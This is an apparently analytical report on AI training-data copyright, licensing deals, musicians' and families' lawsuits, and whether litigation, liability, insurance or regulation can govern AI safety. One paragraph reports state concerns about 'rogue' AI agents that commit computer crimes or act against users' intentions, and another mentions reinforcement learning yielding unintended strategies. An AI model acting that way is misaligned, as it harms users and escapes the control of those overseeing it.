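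How many licensed pictures a developer can find depends on where they look. Shcherbakov and colleagues found almost no clearly licensed images in LAION-5B, but CommonCanvas contains about 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse on stated conditions. The collection is a little over 1% of LAION's size and is skewed towards what people choose to share. In a conference abstract, Peukert, Dalaud and Shcherbakov say they estimate this kind of bias by comparing images that have permissive licences or identifiable owners with the whole dataset. They conclude in the full study that letting creators opt out distorts the data less than requiring permission first. They also suggest that governments could set a standard licence fee by law, or protect developers who follow certain rules from liability.

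### Which capabilities depend on owned works

Literary style is the capability that most clearly depends on copyrighted works. A developer without modern fiction in its training data could probably still sell a useful chatbot, but it would struggle to offer one that writes like a living novelist. Ability in smaller languages is the next most dependent, because publishers hold much of the good text and the open web offers few replacements. Starting from a model already trained on other languages reduces this loss considerably.

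In experiments so far, models trained without the disputed data have lost a little specialist knowledge, and medicine is the only field where the loss showed up consistently. Larger models may lose more, since they could have remembered more. Training without newspapers barely affected what models knew about the recent past, but a chatbot has to retrieve a publisher's article to answer questions about this morning's news.

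Models kept their general knowledge, everyday language and common sense when trained without sites that refuse crawlers, and lost a modest amount under the strictest rule. Code and maths seem to depend least on disputed data, because they have large open collections and answers that computers can check.

These judgements rest on fairly small text models. None of the matched comparisons used a model with more than seven billion parameters. Apertus is the largest model discussed here that respects site owners' opt-outs, but it differs from its rivals in too many ways for a matched comparison. In music, the main evidence that a model can do without the biggest catalogues is Suno's own assessment of v6.

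The owners whose works matter most to a model often can't credibly threaten its developer with a lawsuit. The *New York Times* can pay for years of litigation, yet small English models trained without newspapers performed about as well as those trained with them. A novelist whose complete works cost $81 to imitate could seldom afford to sue alone. Medical and scientific publishers are an exception, because models seem to perform worse without their material and at least one of these publishers, Elsevier, is already in court.

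## Who gains when lawsuits end in licences

Warner and Universal, which could afford to sue, now collect money from AI companies, while a novelist who can't may never receive a licence fee. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports that rights-holders and AI companies had made about 280 licensing deals by April 2026. A deal that suits both parties may do little for the people who made the works, the people who use the models, or developers who can't afford similar terms.

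### Licences as a barrier to entry

EFF argues that private licences will entrench "the best-funded and earliest-arriving companies" and make it harder for small developers, researchers and non-profits to build alternatives. This is partly because a flat fee costs a small company far more per user. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth about $50 million a year. At that price, a company with 500 million users would pay 10 cents per user a year, and a start-up with 100,000 users would pay $500.

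Companies that started early also have an advantage. Suno trained on unlicensed recordings while it was small, and it had hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by the time it settled with Warner and launched licensed models. A start-up that began now would have to negotiate with the same labels before it had any income, and it would have less to offer them. Suno's deal with Warner included acquiring the label's concert service, Songkick, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*.

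Universities and non-profits are worse placed than start-ups to get licences, because they often give their models away and so have no revenue to share with a rights-holder.

Supporters of licensing reply that free copying also favours the largest companies. If nobody has to pay for data, developers compete mainly on computing power, staff and access to customers, and Google and Microsoft have more of these than any newcomer. Even if courts ruled that all training is fair use, rivals wouldn't get Google's access to YouTube's files. The main plaintiffs have rarely sued small start-ups, although Ross Intelligence shut down after Thomson Reuters sued it.

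How a developer pays may matter as much as whether it pays. A share of revenue, which AudioSparx accepted from Stability AI, costs a developer little until its product sells. Smaller owners have also begun to license their work. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) reports that the AI company Sonilo has a deal with the music distributor Symphonic that promises to compensate artists for training, though questions remain about royalties, consent and creative control. The barrier to entry is highest where a few owners hold material that developers can't replace and insist on large payments in advance, and lower for general text models, which lose little without the disputed data.

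The other argument for licences is that they pay for new work. *Market Design for AI* notes that traffic to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared, and that a field experiment found Google's AI summaries divert readers from the publishers they summarise. If people stop publishing because they lose their readers, later models will have less to learn from. But licence fees can prevent this only if they reach the people who do the work.

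### The musicians' suit against the labels

On 5 June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union whose members include session musicians, sued Universal and Warner in New York. It alleges that the labels licensed its members' recordings to Udio, and in Warner's case also to Suno, without paying or crediting the musicians. The union also says the labels refused to tell it which recordings they had licensed.

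The claim is based on a contract, since session musicians seldom own the copyright in the recordings they play on. The American Federation of Musicians' *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* relies on a "new use" clause that has existed in some form since the 1940s. If a label uses a recording for a purpose the contract doesn't cover, it must pay the musicians what they would have earned under the union's agreement for that purpose. For example, if a label puts an old album track in a film, the guitarist on it would receive what the union's film agreement provides.

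The union has no agreement covering AI training. Universal argues that the clause only borrows rates from other agreements, so the company owes nothing when there is no rate to borrow. The union's lawyer conceded that no AI rate exists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians' union lawsuit*. Warner argues that "no contract entitles AFM members to any portion of AI licensing revenues", as Mixmag reported in *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*.

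According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*, the union argues that the clause is ambiguous enough for the case to continue, and that the contract's rates for sampling could set a price for part of the use. It also argues that the duty to notify the union is a separate obligation, because otherwise a label could escape liability by never giving notice. The last argument looks strongest, since a label doesn't need a rate to name the recordings it licensed.

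The union also uses the labels' own words against them. In the 2024 lawsuits against Suno and Udio that led to the settlements, the labels argued that AI songs would "substantially dilute the royalty pools paid out to artists".

Judge Edgardo Ramos gave both sides some encouragement at a hearing in July. He asked the labels why they shouldn't pay the music's authors, but he also compared the case to disputes over rap sampling, which the industry eventually settled through negotiation, and asked why AI was different. He has paused discovery. The labels asked him to dismiss the case in August, and no ruling was public by early December.

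If Ramos dismisses the suit, the musicians will have to win a share through bargaining. Houghton's *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (2026) points out that if the suit continues, the union could obtain the labels' confidential AI licences. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) reported that contract talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records were due to resume on 3 November. The union wants musicians to be able to approve or reject AI uses of their performances, and to be credited and paid.

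Houghton's claim that labels keep all the proceeds of their AI deals goes further than the evidence. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* quotes a staff note in which Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, said that its artists and songwriters would share the revenue from Suno's subscribers. Both Kyncl and the union could be right, because a singer signed to Warner normally has a royalty contract and a session drummer on the same track normally doesn't.

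Anthropic's settlement over pirated books treated creators differently because it resolved a class action, so a judge had to find the terms fair to the whole class, including the authors. Warner and Universal could divide their money from Suno or Udio without a judge's approval, which left the musicians to sue afterwards.

### Why strong rights may still mean low pay

*Market Design for AI* models a market in which creators have full copyright protection and developers must buy everything they train on. An AI company offers prices for content, and creators then decide how much effort to put into their work. In this model, creators are still underpaid and do less good work than would be best for society, even if negotiating costs nothing, because of monopsony, the power of a buyer that has few or no competitors.

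Suppose each unit of quality in a photographer's work is worth $10 to the AI company, and each extra unit costs the photographer more to produce, so that the fifth costs about $5 and the tenth about $10. Ideally, the photographer would produce ten units. But the company would gain nothing by paying $10 a unit. If it offers $5, the photographer produces five units and the company keeps $5 on each, or $25 in total. Offering $4 or $6 would leave it with only $24. So it offers $5, and the photographer produces half the ideal quality.

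The model also predicts an "originality penalty". An AI company prefers representative data, meaning work that resembles what many other people make, so the gap between what creators receive and what would motivate their best work is widest for the most original ones. Over time this could hurt the AI company too. As AI models improve, people rely on them more when they create, their work becomes more alike, and training on that work makes later AI models worse. This can happen even if the company keeps buying new human work.

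These results are theoretical and fit some markets better than others. A freelance illustrator faces a few very large buyers and has little choice. News Corp and Universal are large sellers with several possible customers, so they can resist a low offer. The model may therefore explain what happens to individual creators better than it explains the deals that lawsuits have produced so far.

### Paid for data, but selling less

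*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace such as Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures and also runs an image generator trained on them. The marketplace sets one price for all photographers' work and another for AI pictures. Photographers who leave take their pictures out of the training data, and without any photographers' work the generator would earn nothing.

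In the model, photographers face one of two rules. Under the first, they must allow training if they want to sell on the site, and the marketplace keeps all the AI revenue. Under the second, they may refuse, and those who agree split a share of the AI revenue equally.

The table puts invented numbers into the model's equations. The tastes of 100 customers are spread evenly between two photographers' styles. The stronger photographer's picture is worth $14 to a customer whose taste it matches exactly, and the weaker photographer's is worth $10. Each picture loses up to $10 in value as the customer's taste moves away from it. The AI's pictures match every taste and are worth $13. Photographers receive half the revenue that the rules entitle them to share, and staying on the site costs the weaker one $45 and the stronger one $63.

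| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $9 | $13.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $13 | $13 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 10 | 0 |
| Stronger photographer's sales | 50 | 5 |
| AI sales | 40 | 95 |
| Weaker photographer's profit | $0 | $264 |
| Stronger photographer's profit | $162 | $280 |
| Marketplace's profit | $790 | $651 |
| Customers' total gain | $130 | $1 |

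If the weaker photographer isn't paid for training, she must sell ten pictures to cover her costs. The marketplace wants to keep her data, so it holds the price of photographers' work at $9, low enough for her to sell ten. Once she earns money from the AI, she will stay even if nobody buys her pictures. The marketplace can then charge more for photographers' work, which sends customers to the AI even though it is no better or cheaper than before.

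Both photographers become richer and the combined gain of all parties rises from $1,082 to $1,196, but customers and the marketplace are worse off. Luo and colleagues find that as the AI improves, the marketplace keeps raising the price of photographers' work until the AI makes every sale. Photographers' only income is then payments for training data.

The result depends on the marketplace needing its creators to stay. That is a reasonable assumption for Shutterstock but a poor one for Midjourney, which took pictures from the open web and loses nothing when an illustrator quits. The effect also weakens if customers find it hard to get what they want from the AI. The model treats the quality of each photographer's work as fixed, so it can't show whether someone who sells nothing would keep taking good pictures. *Market Design for AI* focuses on that decision about effort.

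### Bargaining as a group

*Market Design for AI* proposes an intermediary that negotiates with the AI company for all creators together. This would stop the company from pushing down each creator's price separately. The intermediary would pay creators, including those who make original work, according to what their work contributes. Each payment would combine a fixed sum with an amount that rises with creators' effort. The proposal assumes that the intermediary knows how much effort each creator made and represents creators faithfully. The musicians' suit is about whether the labels represented them faithfully, since the labels negotiated with Suno and Udio and the session players say they got nothing.

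Collecting societies such as Germany's GEMA already do something similar for songwriters. Collective licensing could also lower the barrier to entry, because a society can offer every developer the same terms. In the United States, court orders require the two largest societies for songwriters, ASCAP and BMI, to license anyone who asks, and a judge sets the fee if the parties can't agree. An AI licence on those terms, with a fee based on revenue, would meet much of EFF's objection.

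Licensing would not pay most creators much. If a developer paid $100 million for the two billion pictures behind Stable Diffusion, each picture would earn five cents before administrative costs. A photographer with 1,000 pictures in the collection would get $50.

A collective deal can also favour one developer. In 2008 Google agreed to settle lawsuits over its scanning of library books, and the agreement included a registry to collect money and distribute it to authors and publishers. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, objected on behalf of academic authors. She thought many of them would rather have their books freely available than earn fees from them. In 2011 Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement, partly because it would have given Google an effective monopoly over books whose owners never came forward.

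US policymakers have so far preferred voluntary licensing. In its May 2025 guidance, the Copyright Office favoured letting the licensing market develop without government intervention. Jurcys and Fenwick report that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress explore voluntary licensing mechanisms and leave fair use to the courts.

### Does strict enforcement move AI elsewhere?

Some opponents of compulsory licensing say it would give China the lead in AI. President Trump said in 2025 that paying for every article or book a model learns from was "not doable", and others who agree add that the United States can't win the AI race if developers have to do so. The claim about China is a prediction, and nobody has documented a major developer moving its training to another country because of copyright enforcement. Such a move would be hard to detect, since developers seldom say where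 they train.

Stability AI apparently trained its model abroad, but there is no evidence that it chose the location to avoid UK copyright law, although Getty's British case against the company is sometimes cited as an example of this. Developers everywhere rent computing power from American cloud companies for ordinary commercial reasons.

Companies do change where they offer products. ByteDance kept Seedance 2.0 available in China while it suspended the global release. Laws that made technology companies pay for news have had a similar effect. Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014 rather than pay a compulsory fee, and reopened it in 2022 after the law changed. In Canada, Meta responded to such a law in 2023 by removing news from Facebook and Instagram, while Google kept carrying news and agreed to pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

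Whether a developer gains by training abroad depends on the law where it sells. According to a recital in the EU's AI Act, which guides how courts read the law, developers offering general-purpose models in Europe should respect EU copyright opt-outs wherever they trained. The UK has no equivalent rule, and unless Getty wins its appeal, a developer can train abroad and offer the finished model to British customers. British photographers would then gain little from a strict UK rule on training, because it would cover only developers that chose to train in the UK.

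## What this implies for AI safety governance by lawsuit

Copyright owners have made some AI developers buy their data, filter outputs or postpone a launch. This has led some people who worry about dangerous AI to want to fund copyright suits to slow AI down. Others hope suits over harm done by AI will make developers more careful, much as fear of the record labels seems to have made Stability AI careful about copyrighted songs.

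### Paying for copyright suits to slow AI

In 2022 a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, suggested funding artists' lawsuits against OpenAI. The contributor argued that safety research needs time, so anything that slows the growth of AI's abilities is useful. Models need enormous amounts of data, most of which developers hadn't licensed, so a ruling that made them buy licences would leave them with less data and weaker models. Artists couldn't afford the lawsuits needed to win such a ruling, but a rich backer could pay for them, as the investor Peter Thiel had secretly paid for the privacy suit that bankrupted the news site Gawker in 2016.

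A year later a contributor to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum drafted a plan for funding creators' legal action. The main argument this time was that existing laws could be enforced immediately, whereas new AI laws would take years and companies would lobby to weaken them. One supporter compared safety advocates to environmentalists who want to stop a coal plant. If the neighbours sue because the plant will spoil their view, the environmentalists should help them, even though their own concern is carbon.

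The comparison works only while the neighbours refuse to settle. Copyright owners often settle, because many want to be paid and don't object to the technology. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $20 billion by the end of March 2026. At that rate, its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books cost about four weeks' revenue. The settlement did not require the company to test its models or limit what they can do.

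Even a complete victory for copyright owners would have unwelcome effects. Large companies could buy licences that start-ups can't afford, and developers in countries that enforce copyright weakly would gain an advantage. A commenter on the EA Forum also doubted that laws applied after the event would work for an AI that might suddenly become more dangerous, perhaps while still in development.

Scarce data could also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which needs far less copyrighted text than training a model to predict human writing. A model trained to predict text mostly imitates people, whereas reinforcement learning teaches a model whatever behaviour earns a reward, which may include strategies its developers never intended. Some commenters therefore thought that copyright pressure might produce a more dangerous system. Developers have since combined the two methods, mainly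 to improve coding and mathematics, so copyright probably had little to do with the change.

The experiments on removing disputed data suggest a more serious problem with the plan, which is that a successful copyright campaign would do the most damage to the abilities that worry safety researchers least. Literary style seems to depend most on works that somebody owns, and coding and mathematics least. Far more people fear an AI that can write software to attack a power grid or improve itself than one that writes like a famous novelist.

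The suits can backfire too. The programmers who sued over Copilot lost on appeal, and Anthropic now cites their defeat in defending itself against music publishers. One critic on the EA Forum warned that nuisance lawsuits would turn sympathetic staff at AI companies against safety advocates. A LessWrong commenter objected on principle that anyone who wants to ban these models should campaign openly for a ban.

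### Six conditions and three kinds of harm

Lawsuits over harm from AI at least concern safety directly. They rely on tort liability, the duty to pay for harm one has wrongfully caused. Whether they will work as well as copyright suits depends on how many of the advantages of copyright holders the victims share.

Copyright owners had the most influence when the work had an identifiable owner, the law set a range of damages in advance, and the owner could trace the copying. It also helped if the same plaintiffs sued repeatedly, the defendant could pay, and a settlement or court order could change the product. The table applies these six conditions to a chatbot that contributes to one user's death, a small loss to each of millions of people, and a catastrophe that kills a very large number of people. The entries are judgements about US law.

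| Condition | One user's death | Small losses to millions | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable claimant | Yes, the family | Weak, since few people notice the loss | Too many victims, or none left to sue |
| Damages set in advance | No, a jury decides afterwards | Often, if a state sues | No |
| Traceable cause | Partly, since chat logs survive but a death has many causes | Weak for any one person | Uncertain, especially if someone misused a public model |
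| Repeat plaintiffs | Growing, through specialist lawyers | Strong, through state attorneys general | None |
| Solvent defendant | Some are | Usually | Probably not |
| Available remedy | Money, and sometimes a safer design | Money and a safer design | None after the event |

### A death, and who pays for it

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued the company's two founders and Google. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records, the defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred every claim and that an app is not a product. These arguments matter because US law holds makers of defective products to a stricter standard than people who publish ideas.

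Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue in May 2025 and was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also ruled that the app is a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age verification, but not for claims about the ideas it expresses. That distinction could help other families, but no higher court reviewed it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia formally ended the case in October. Three other family suits against the company also ended that month. The terms are not in the court file.

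According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by late October 2026. Chat logs help families because they record the chatbot's exact replies to the user. But a log can't show that the conversation caused the death the way an audio fingerprint can show whether a recording was in the training data. Suicide usually has several causes, and a defendant will point to the others.

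OpenAI faces many more of these suits. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 that are proceeding together in California. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), one of the plaintiffs is a father in Lebanon who blames ChatGPT for the death of his 15-year-old son. No court has decided whether the allegations in these suits are true.

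The families don't know one another, but their lawyers work together. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners brought four of the suits in October after filing a dozen earlier ones, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Such a group can reuse evidence and legal research from one case in the next, as the record labels do against AI music companies.

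Companies have changed their products around the time of such suits, although none has lost one.

| Date | Change to the product | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces pop-ups that direct users to a suicide hotline | Garcia sued at the same time |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas parents had sued days earlier |
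| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | The parents of a 16-year-old had sued in August |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Several suits were pending, and regulators and senators were also pressing the company |

The timing is good evidence that the suits, and the publicity around them, hastened these changes. The most drastic change, ending teenagers' chats, is the hardest to attribute to the suits because regulators and lawmakers were also acting. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had demanded information from the company that September, California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and two senators had proposed banning them for minors the day before the company's announcement. No court had ordered the company to give up this part of its audience. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI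 Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company calling its steps "more conservative than our peers".

Copyright still got results faster. In September 2025 Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it remove chatbots based on Disney characters, and many of them disappeared within weeks, without a lawsuit. Garcia had sued almost a year earlier, yet teenagers could still talk freely to the company's chatbots. Removing a few characters costs much less than turning away young users, which accounts for part of the difference. Disney could also show the infringement with a screenshot, and the law had already set the damages.

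Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, three days before Garcia ended her case. The company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Lawsuits were probably not the only cause. The company also struggled for revenue, and its founders and dozens of employees had left for Google in 2024 (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

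Character.ai plans to keep operating while it looks for a buyer, and Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to its intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Anyone with a new claim over the company's past conduct may have to compete with other creditors for its remaining assets. Giella reports that 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of users' data, which includes children's private chats.

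### Small losses and state attorneys general

Suppose an AI assistant's bad tax advice costs ten million users $20 each. The total loss is $200 million, but no one will hire a lawyer over $20. A class action could combine the claims, but many companies' terms of service require users to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator.

State attorneys general can avoid both problems. They sue under consumer protection laws, which often set a penalty for each violation, and they don't need a victim to come forward. They resemble the record labels, which can claim fixed damages and have permanent legal staff.

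Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms range from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice. The states also raise concerns about "rogue" agents, AI programs that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If that count succeeds, a state will have used an ordinary consumer law against a risk that AI safety researchers usually expect a specialised regulator to handle.

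Social media companies have already faced this kind of litigation. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had set a $375 million penalty against Meta in the state's lawsuit.

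US law protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the Los Angeles plaintiff sued over design features such as endless feeds. Judge Conway made a similar distinction between content and design in the Character.AI case. The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. Meta has appealed, and Google said it would.

The sum was trivial for companies of this size, but thousands of people have brought similar suits. If 2,000 of them won $6 million each, the defendants would owe $12 billion. The companies have since avoided verdicts by settling. YouTube settled a second Los Angeles case a month before trial (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap followed (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th-Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Four companies also settled the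 first federal test case brought by a school district, and the next is due in January 2027, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026).

The states got much more when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general in August 2026, within ten days of the start of a trial in California. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes a deal worth up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to restrict teenagers' use at night, limit their daily time on its apps and, within a year, tell adults, teenagers and children under 13 apart. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents.

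Unlike Anthropic's settlement with authors, Meta's settlement with the states deals with the harm itself, because the states sued over its product's design. It also addresses a fear that AI companies share, that a careful company will lose customers to careless ones. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent rules, Meta must tighten its own limits further and pay about $5 billion more. Large new apps that attract teenagers can also affect these terms.

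The remedy has weaknesses. The auditor's recommendations do not bind Meta, and the reports will apparently stay confidential. Arturo Béjar, who used to lead child safety work at Meta, said the settlement "addresses but does not solve" the main problems. The remedy also came late. The states sued in October 2023, 13 years after Instagram's launch, so a generation of children had grown up with the design before anyone changed it.

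### Shavell's four factors

A chatbot company can still improve its product after the first lawsuits, but improvements would come too late after a catastrophe. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives a general framework for comparing liability, which influences companies through the prospect of paying later, with regulation, which sets requirements in advance. It identifies four factors that determine which works better.

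A company usually knows more than a regulator about its activities and what it would cost to make them safer. Liability lets it use that knowledge to choose precautions, whereas a badly informed regulator may demand useless ones. This favours liability for AI to some extent, since developers understand their models better than officials do. But even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will do, and companies have little reason to publish research that would expose them to claims.

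Ability to pay matters because a company that can't cover the full harm has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $100 million on a precaution that halves the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so society should want it. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so the precaution is worth just $25 million to it and it will not pay for it. The precaution would make financial sense only to a company worth at least $200 billion. Economists use the term "judgment-proof" for a defendant whose assets are too small to pay for the harm.

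Companies may also never be sued, because the harm may be too thinly spread to notice, appear years later, or have no provable source. If criminals plan a cyberattack with an AI model, for instance, the victims might never learn which model the criminals used. This is a reason to prefer regulation to lawsuits, as is the ability-to-pay problem.

The last factor is administrative cost. Liability is often cheaper than regulation because regulators have to check every company all the time, while courts need to act only when something goes wrong. The advantage is smaller when a single case can cost a plaintiff $20 million, as the New York Times's AI lawsuits have.

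Shavell concluded that liability and regulation should often operate together. By his criteria, liability is well suited to minor harms caused by solvent companies, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to an identifiable customer. The case for regulation is strongest for catastrophes, because the company probably can't pay and the people who would have sued may be dead.

### Making near misses expensive

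Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts or legislatures should hold developers strictly liable for harm from the dangerous abilities of advanced AI. Strict liability makes a company pay even if it took reasonable care, as it does for businesses that use explosives. Under the ordinary rule, negligence, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. For advanced AI there may be no known precaution that would have been enough, and Weil wants developers to pay for the harm if they go ahead anyway.

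Weil would also use punitive damages to charge developers for the risk of disasters that haven't happened. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million, but nobody could collect damages for the catastrophe because the company would be bankrupt. Suppose the system also has a 1 in 20 chance of a smaller accident that does $1 million of damage and reveals the same underlying fault. If a court added $200 million in punitive damages in the smaller case, the developer would pay $10 million on average (a twentieth of $200 million), which would give it the right incentive before any catastrophe occurred. Weil would reserve the largest awards for accidents that developers could have prevented with the same measures that reduce the catastrophic risk.

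The main weakness is that a catastrophe may come without a smaller accident first. A system that behaves well in minor matters and fails only once would never produce the lawsuit the idea depends on. Juries would also have to estimate the probability of events that have never occurred, and experts' estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

US law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards more than nine times the victim's actual loss will be constitutional. The award in the example is 200 times the loss. Copyright law offers a possible way around this limit. Appeals courts have reviewed statutory damages more leniently, and two of them upheld awards of $9,250 and $22,500 per song against people who had shared music files. A legislature could set a fixed sum for serious AI near misses,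 as Congress did for copied songs, and courts might be more willing to enforce it.

Punitive damages on this scale could still bankrupt a small developer, so Weil would also require liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has reason to check whether its customers are careful.

### Would insurers make developers careful?

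Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) asks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* when insurers do enough to outweigh it. Insurers can charge careless customers more, make them bear part of each loss, inspect them, refuse cover, or fund safety research. They have also failed, for example by underpricing risk to win business and by encouraging customers to hide information or comply only superficially.

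Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks insurers could have the most effect on rare disasters. Customers who fear faulty products already push companies to fix everyday problems, but nothing similar restrains a company that might harm strangers on a huge scale. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. He expects a broad requirement to buy limited cover to do little, and would rather require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophic losses, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would provide this cover. He would bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

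A jointly owned insurer would give each developer a reason to care whether the others are safe, because they would share one another's losses. But if three or four companies own the insurer that inspects them, they could also agree to be lenient. Pricing is an even harder problem, because an AI insurer would have to guess, without the millions of accidents that a car insurer can learn from. Trout considers these objections and points to cover for nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics as precedents.

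Insurance also has limits. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, observes that private insurers cope best when it's easy to identify the victims and measure the loss, and that governments often have to step in for nuclear-scale accidents. US reactor operators, for example, buy private cover and share an industry fund of roughly $16 billion, and Congress limits their liability beyond that. Tran also asks why taxpayers should cover losses from a private technology that, unlike vaccines, may not provide a public good. A catastrophe that crossed borders might exceed the remedies any single country could provide, and some victims would live in countries with no insurance market or working courts.

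### What delay does to judges

Wilf-Townsend accepts that courts could in principle decide the major questions about AI, but he thinks they are too slow. It was clear in late 2022 that courts would have to decide whether AI training infringes copyright, but more than three years later they still hadn't settled it, and the industry had grown enormously. He calculates that the amount Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on AI in 2026 would rank 25th in the world if it were a country's economic output, between Sweden and Argentina.

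He argues that most big questions about AI have a plausible legal answer on each side, which leaves judges room to choose, and that few judges will choose an answer that could wreck a major industry. They may instead rule on narrower grounds, as he thinks Judge Alsup did by holding Anthropic liable for piracy but not for training. Delay therefore favours whoever keeps building while the courts deliberate, even if no judge intends it.

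The copyright record fits this fairly well. The one AI developer to lose a fair use appeal, Ross Intelligence, had closed five years earlier, so the ruling threatened no active business. Judge Stein's decision on OpenAI will be a better test because it could affect a large company that is still operating.

The argument is weaker for suits over harm. A court can order a chatbot company to check its users' ages without endangering the industry, so judges have less reason to hold back. Juries have ruled against Meta despite its size, though the remedies so far leave its business intact. The danger for AI safety arises when a remedy would cost as much as a ban on unlicensed training, as an order to withdraw a leading model might. Once hospitals, banks and armies depend on that model, judges will be very reluctant to order its withdrawal, whatever the evidence.

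Delay can also hurt developers. Wilf-Townsend notes that health companies may avoid useful AI tools because nobody can tell them who would be liable for a mistake. This uncertainty can discourage careful companies while letting bolder ones go ahead.

### When the threat grows too large

Governments can also remove a legal threat. *The U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits*, published on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, sets out a proposal for President Trump to do this using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He would effectively order copyright owners to license their works for AI training, and a single federal tribunal would set reasonable fees.

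The argument for this is that statutory damages and class actions together allow claims far larger than the value of the works, or even of the companies. Observers estimated that Anthropic avoided $1 trillion in liability by settling, or roughly $150,000 for each of seven million pirated files, though the final list of works would have limited the total to $72 billion. The blog adds that China's courts are unlikely to tolerate such claims, so the United States could lose its lead in a technology with military uses through years of litigation.

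Trump has not adopted the plan, and a court might well reject it. The Defense Production Act is normally used to obtain goods for national defence, and using it to impose compulsory copyright licences for commercial chatbots would stretch it considerably. The government has instead supported OpenAI in court. But the proposal shows that a very large legal threat can provoke a political response. The record labels have kept their power over start-ups like Suno partly because these companies are too small for Washington to rescue.

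Congress has done this in other industries. In 1986, after lawsuits had helped drive several vaccine makers out of the market, it limited injured children's right to sue and set up a fund that compensates them without proof of fault. In 2005 it blocked most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, without creating a fund for victims. Weil's plan could provoke the same response, because damages large enough to deter a catastrophe would also give developers a strong reason to lobby for immunity.

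### Rules and audits before anyone is hurt

A regulator can act before anyone is harmed. It can require tests before a company releases a product, inspect the company's premises, and stop a launch. US drug law, for example, bans the sale of a new medicine until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe and effective. A regulator can use these powers on a start-up with no assets as easily as on Google, which makes regulation useful against companies that couldn't pay a court judgment.

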